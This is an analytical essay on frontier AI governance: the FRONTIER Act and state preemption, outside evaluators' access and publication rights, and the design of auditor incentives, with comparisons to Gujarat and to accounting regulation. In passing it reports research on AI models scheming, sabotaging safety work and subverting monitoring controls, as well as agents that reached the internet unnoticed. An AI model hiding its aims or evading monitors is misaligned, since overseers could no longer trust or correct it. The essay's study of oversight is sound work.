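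Mandatory approval might also protect the largest companies from competition, since they can best afford lawyers, evaluators and months without sales. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act. That doesn't prove the bill is bad, because a company may sincerely want rules that also benefit it. The sponsors reply that the bill targets only a few companies. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill ties coverage to large investments in AI and so spares startups.

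This reply is fairly convincing for now, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, so she could not extend the bill to smaller companies if their models became dangerous. It would be better to let her lower the thresholds too.

The most serious objection is that the tests are not good enough to decide who may sell a model. A pass mark would turn an uncertain score into a yes or no, and the public would take a yes as proof of safety. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the FRONTIER Act because it avoids writing technical standards into law. Licensed verifiers can change their methods as the science improves, but that doesn't make today's tests more accurate, and two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same model.

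The tests are more useful for blocking a release than for approving one. If a model completes an attack on a realistic network and testers can easily get past its safeguards, officials have direct evidence of danger. If the model doesn't complete the attack, the testers may not have tried hard enough. Unreliable tests are therefore a good reason to reject a system that certifies models as safe when they pass, but a much weaker reason to deny the government the power to stop a model that has clearly failed a test.

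The law could require developers to submit models for testing and let regulators block a release when there is strong evidence of danger. This would avoid the worst of these problems, though some dangerous models would still be released. A full approval system would stop more of them only if its reviewers could recognize them, and it would delay many safe models.

### Federal law and the states

Companies have wanted a federal law partly because it could replace state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

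The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the ban.

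As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override less state law, but with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Because "new" is ambiguous, the ban might spare existing state laws, or it might cover every state duty that goes beyond the federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the wider package to federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

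Those states would lose less protection than one might expect. The bill's yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one, its incident definition is broader, and its fines can accumulate daily. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The larger loss would be the freedom to require more than the bill does. For example, states probably couldn't adopt Governor Newsom's November recommendation of independent testing throughout training.

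On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting that she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died, which is stricter than the federal rule on timing but weaker on which incidents must be reported.

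The administration has tried to limit state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

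In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to committee, and Broadband Breakfast's late-November coverage mentions the rewrite but no hearing. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

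Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the number normally needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Any bill will probably need Republican votes, which may be harder to get if it drops the override of stricter state laws.

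## Who carries out the tests and audits, and what may they see?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, American law leaves developers free to choose which outsiders examine their models and what those outsiders may see. Most have chosen government institutes, small nonprofits and a few security firms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. Anthropic has largely kept that promise with one nonprofit, METR. The contracts OpenAI announced in November give its evaluators much less access.

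### Government institutes and nonprofits

UK AISI and CAISI don't need developers as customers, so UK AISI could build cyber ranges that no company had ordered. But both institutes test under voluntary agreements, like the ones OpenAI signed with them, and each developer decides how much to show. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so they were less likely to notice a bad intention in GPT-5 that never led to a bad action.

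The institutes also mostly test models, not companies, so they would have no occasion to count the Tarn employees who can copy the weights.

In February 2025 the American institute tried sharing the work with a commercial tester. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a plan in which the two would develop tests together and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. This would save the government the cost of building its own testing operation. But developers could choose whether to send the institute their results, so they could keep bad ones private.

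The nonprofits are more specialized. METR studies what AI agents can do by themselves and whether a company's controls would catch them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims while working against its developer. SecureBio measures skill in biology, and Transluce builds tools for understanding how models behave. These groups have found weaknesses that developers missed. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and reported new vulnerabilities in March 2026. It later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood researcher and reported new vulnerabilities there in October 2026.

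Some of their findings are only comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

The nonprofits' independence is also open to question. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that free use of their products and access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship". According to NPR, METR also disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. The French technology site Clubic reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic. METR's critical review of Anthropic in May is evidence against the strongest version of that charge, though people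 with friends at a company may still unintentionally give it the benefit of the doubt.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers.

Assessors are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

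### Firms that test and firms that attest

Accounting firms do a different job from these groups. To attest that a company kept a promise, an accountant works out what records should exist if it did, examines a sample of them, and signs an opinion that another accountant could check. At Tarn, she would compare the list of twelve employees with the server's access logs, and she would not need to know how the model works. But to judge whether Tarn's biologists could have missed a dangerous ability, she would need to know which prompts and tools bring out such abilities, and accountants are not trained in that.

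Model testers have that knowledge, but most have no established procedure for checking that a company's records are complete, and no professional body can take away their license for signing carelessly. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that large accounting firms will have little trouble hiring technical staff but will struggle to fit their work into a method that meets auditing standards. Both men run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from the new profession they call for, but their description of the gap seems right.

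The Illinois act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit. A joint research project need not create such an interest, so the claim that the act forbids testers from auditing companies with which they have research relationships overstates the law.

The act also lets an auditor contract with technical experts. An accounting firm could therefore sign the report and pay a testing group to examine the models. A single firm could also combine both skills, as the consulting company Accenture did in 2026 by buying Faculty, a British AI specialist. But a firm large enough to do this is more likely to have other business with the developers it assesses.

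### What each kind of access can rule out

Even a skilled assessor can only rule out what her access lets her check.

| Access | What the assessor can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | That the safeguards stop everyone, once she has got past them | Dangerous abilities hidden by refusals and filters; any danger in unreleased models |
| Early versions | An obvious danger in the version she tested | A danger that later training adds |
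| Versions without safeguards | That refusals or filters explain a low score | That a more skilled tester would get a higher score |
| Reasoning records | That the model wrote out a bad motive in the runs she read | A motive that the model did not write down |
| Model internals (the weights, and the numbers the model computes as it runs) | Little with confidence so far, though she may find signs of hidden knowledge or motives | Anything that current methods cannot read |
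| Documents and logs | That the company's claims contradict the records it gave her | That the company withheld other records or never kept them |
| Private staff interviews | That the people she asked know of an undisclosed problem, if they are candid | A problem that nobody noticed or dares to mention |

Developers have given outside testers more access to model versions and reasoning records over time. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group's conclusion that it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google,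 Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning.

An assessor with access to documents can see evidence that the public can't, but readers then have to rely on her judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report drew heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report.

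Access to records is also of limited use without time to read them. In METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the three researchers had so many messages and files to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

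Interviews can make up for some of this, because an employee may know which of those files matters. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Employees are less likely to do so if the company picks who may talk.

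### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow.

Anthropic soon named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find faults, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's assessments.

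Accenture also works with Anthropic to sell AI tools to other companies, through a joint business group the two announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A harsh report from an Accenture team could put at risk a business worth far more to the firm than the assessment. The evaluators may want such contracts themselves, but that doesn't weaken their argument. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the conflict.

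NPR also reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access. By mid-October, however, Anthropic was saying that all its evaluator partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### The dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, Anthropic treats the amount of computing that went into a model as a commercial secret, but such figures mattered to METR's first review of the company's sabotage report.

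Earlier agreements had settled the question in different ways. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, also without pay, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, and METR approved the final text. For METR's report on four developers earlier in the year, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

METR published its own proposal on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also said in October that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

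Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

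METR accepted restrictions in return. The team may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, and it works apart from METR's other staff, even those who have separate projects with Anthropic. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could reach competitors, since evaluators may also work for other developers. But architecture can affect safety, so METR would need to know if, for example, Anthropic built a model that could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval.

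The agreement with METR belongs to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Until it does, a favorable review from SecureBio will deserve less trust than one from METR, however good the work, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one.

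METR has since published reviews of two other sections of the August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Boise State Public Radio says outside evaluators have raised public awareness, citing a recent report on how much Anthropic's use of AI has sped up its model development. The station says the report has caused concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

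### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. All three fired researchers warned that the firings would scare former colleagues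 into silence.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says its investigation confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information, in "a significant breach of trust". According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. OpenAI endorsed the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

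These statements do not show who is right. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may have been glad to lose some of its critics. Either way, employees who deal with assessors now have reason to say less unless they know exactly what they may share.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the relationship has continued. METR published its attack on OpenAI's monitoring system on October 22 and received a new contract in November.

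### OpenAI's November contracts

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI connected the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

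Of the engagements with a stated length, Apollo Research's is the longest. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

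UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will give the researchers relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, and that the company may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavorable.

The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from rumors, but an employee who wanted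 to report a problem confidentially would have to go elsewhere.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, who may read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

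Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, so the public would not learn of any faults Transluce found in them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, will receive the full findings and can act on them, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

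METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models. The blogger thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check.

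None of the four contracts is mainly for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. They are closer to tests than to audits. Von Arx also criticizes the assessors' lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI employees message one another. An outsider reading those messages might have learned that, weeks before the July break-in, one OpenAI team had noticed its agents reaching the internet.

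OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objects that the company gave each assessor different terms. Some variation is reasonable, because an assessor studying training data needs different access from one studying how a company makes decisions. But separate negotiations make it easier for a developer to offer less to an assessor it expects to be critical.

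Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo might find signs of subversion in that part but could not rule it out in the rest.

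## Who should choose, pay and discipline the auditors?

Illinois will let a developer hire and pay its own auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents an open bribe, but the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again next year, so she can gain by being lenient even if nobody asks her to.

### What leniency is worth

Suppose Tarn Labs pays an audit firm $1 million a year, of which $300,000 is profit. The firm expects to keep the work for five years, so Tarn is worth $1.5 million to it. One of the firm's auditors discovers that Tarn skipped a test it had promised to run. If she reports this, the chance of losing Tarn as a client rises by 40 percentage points, which costs the firm $600,000 on average. If she leaves it out, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and the firm loses $6 million in fines and business. That costs $300,000 on average,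 so the firm is $300,000 better off if she keeps quiet.

A government can change this result in two ways. It can raise the chance of getting caught above 10%, so that the firm would do better to report the skipped test. Or it can give Tarn no say in who audits it, so that an honest report would cost the firm nothing. Many auditors would report the problem even if doing so lost them money, but when clients choose their auditors, the ones who wouldn't are likely to win more business.

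The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An accounting firm with a thousand clients loses little if one leaves. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically consider a client a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, at equal fees, would need seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI might need a higher limit, though a firm could also reduce its dependence by taking clients outside frontier AI.

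Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't solve the problem either, because a harsh report could still cost an assessor its access to unreleased models.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines a "second-party" assessor as one who has a contract with the company under review, and a "third-party" assessor as one who has none. By that definition, the auditors that Illinois requires will be second parties.

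### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the plants no longer chose or paid the auditor.

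The old system's rules were already strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

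The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
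- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new rules reduced these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more honestly for the plants where the new rules had changed their incentives.

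About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated her readings, and an auditor facing repeat visits might still want a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

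The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to factories. Repeat checks are less suited to enforcing honesty in AI audits. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but two competent auditors who examine Tarn's safety framework might honestly disagree about whether its staff have real authority to delay a release. Repeat checks would work best on facts, such as how many people can access the weights or whether the biologists tested the released version.

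Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year. With four or five qualified AI auditors, random assignment would soon send the same auditors back to the same developer. It might also send biology specialists to check a data center's security.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year, and to publish a summary. The employer hires the auditor. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

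The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could use the same software, but only one might need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it did not apply or used no such tool.

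Nearly all the published audit results were above 0.8 on the usual measure, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. A result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which covers an earlier count from the same project, reports that the researchers suspected employers of withholding unfavorable audits. A bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might advise an employer that breaking the audit law was less risky than publishing. Lenient auditors or fair software could also explain the good results, and the published audits are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

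The city did little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about automated hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

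Frontier developers will find it harder to avoid an audit by saying that the law doesn't cover them, because they are few and well known, and the computing and revenue thresholds leave less room for interpretation. Illinois also requires developers to publish a redacted copy of every audit report, so they can't legally publish only the favorable ones.

New York's failure of enforcement is more relevant. Illinois officials will read audit reports on a much harder subject than hiring statistics, and the developer may have removed some of the evidence. If the officials are no more thorough than New York's were, a careless auditor would have little reason to fear being caught. Someone could check the officials' work, as the Comptroller checked the city's, by having specialists review a few of the same reports.

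### Audits of platforms and public companies

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison for frontier AI in one respect, because it covers a few very large companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the first audit reports came out in late 2024. The platforms chose the auditors, often large accounting firms. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

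The first round showed that accounting firms would accept this work and that large technology companies could complete a compulsory audit, but it provided little evidence of how lenient the auditors were. To measure that, an auditor the platform had not chosen would have to repeat part of an audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to set standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspect their work and punish bad auditors. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

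The board's inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the audit opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across the profession because the board tends to pick riskier audits, and an unsupported opinion can still be correct. But the figures suggest that inspection alone does not make auditors careful, even when a bad report can lead to fines or the loss of the right to practice.

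Inspection also fails if the auditor knows which audits the inspectors will check. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Inspectors of AI auditors would find it harder to surprise them, because with only five or six audits a year to choose from, each auditor could expect an inspection often. The small number might also be an advantage, since the inspectors could review every audit instead of a sample.

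### Ways to choose and pay

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks | Developer | Developer | The auditor gains by pleasing her client |
| Regulator assigns | Government agency | Developer, at a fixed rate | Officials may choose for political reasons |
| Pooled levy | Committee under an independent fund | All covered developers, through the fund | It needs several new institutions |
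| Competing licensed IVOs | Developer, from a list of licensed firms | Developer | Developers can look for the most lenient firm |

An overseer like the PCAOB could be added to any of these designs.

The simplest change would be to let a regulator assign the auditor and bill the developer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has a similar power. It can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. Assignment by the regulator removes most of the auditor's reason to please the developer, though the auditor might still hope for a job there.

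An auditor chosen by government officials might try to please them instead of the company she audits. An administration that disliked Anthropic could assign it an unusually hostile auditor and give a friendlier company a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones. A fixed rotation among qualified auditors would leave officials less discretion than letting them choose an auditor each time.

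Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from an independently governed fund. The law would require developers to pay into it, with fees based on how much work their models create for evaluators. A committee would invite licensed IVOs to bid for each assessment, check their skills, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices, and choose the evaluator. The developer could object to a documented conflict or a missing qualification but could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work. It would not pay more for finding more faults, because that would replace a bias toward leniency with one toward severity.

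The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat assessments and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block them. The repeat assessments are the proposal's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat visits. IVOs could not sell the companies advice on fixing the problems they found. A similar rule covering all consulting would prohibit commercial ties such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

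The levy would cost the companies little. If Tarn has revenue of $10 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise $1 million, roughly the price of an audit at the second assurance level. But the levy has to be compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues illustrate why with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which protects its members from month to month, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

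The larger burden is building the institutions the proposal needs: a body to license IVOs, a fund administrator, organizations to certify individual evaluators, others to test their methods, and an authority to settle disputes about access. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of these do not exist or lack the mandate. The structure might be worth building for hundreds of hospitals and employers, but for a handful of frontier developers, a state could get much of the benefit by assigning auditors from a short list, setting the fee and paying to repeat part of each audit.

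Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues point out that an insurer wants an accurate estimate of risk because it loses money when the estimate is too low. This incentive works better for ordinary failures than for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that looks for risks of the larger accident.

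Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a specific payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress toward one by the end of 2026, but in November OpenAI was still choosing its own assessors.

### Would competition raise quality?

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to do the job better or more cheaply. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its license.

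Fathom makes much the same case for the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs. It argues that competing verifiers can keep up with a fast-changing technology better than a law can, and that the government could revoke the license of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

Competition among IVOs should produce better tests if their customers want to find hidden dangers, but quick, favorable reports if that is what customers want. A developer has some reason to want the truth, since a disaster could ruin the company, but it also has a product to release, which gives it a reason to prefer a quick, favorable report.

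Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid government-designated credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In Gujarat, too, auditors competed hard, and audits ended up selling for less than an honest set of measurements cost.

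Fathom argues that a lenient IVO would lose its license. That threat works only if someone notices the leniency, and catastrophes are too rare to show which IVOs are careless. Suppose a careful IVO would hold Tarn's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lenient one would let it rise to 1 in 100. Even under the lenient IVO, Tarn would have a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. The government would then see two clean records and might renew both licenses. Smaller incidents and near misses would provide more evidence, if developers reported them.

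A regulator might also hesitate to revoke a license if only three firms held one. The developers that relied on the offending firm would need a new verifier at once, and the other two firms might not have enough staff to take them on. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed over its work for Enron, the largest American companies had four big firms to choose from instead of five, and an AI market could start with even fewer.

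A single verifier, though, would have no rival to expose its mistakes and little reason to develop new tests. Competition is more likely to improve quality if IVOs compete to satisfy someone who wants accurate results, as they would when bidding to the committee that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The FRONTIER Act could keep its licensed market and still take the choice of IVO away from the developer.

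### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an AI equivalent of the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay staff more than the government does, but a government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation when they broke the rules. To check an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats, and several governments might appoint members so that no single government could control it.

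Kalkar and colleagues would give similar powers to the body that licenses IVOs. It would review some assessments at random, some because they were especially important and some because they had drawn credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its license.

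Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?*, who disagreed about who should accredit auditors. Some also worried that formal standards would limit what an assessor looked for. Inspecting the auditors raises the same concern. If inspectors mark auditors down for skipping an item on a checklist but not for missing a danger the checklist leaves out, the auditors will concentrate on the checklist.

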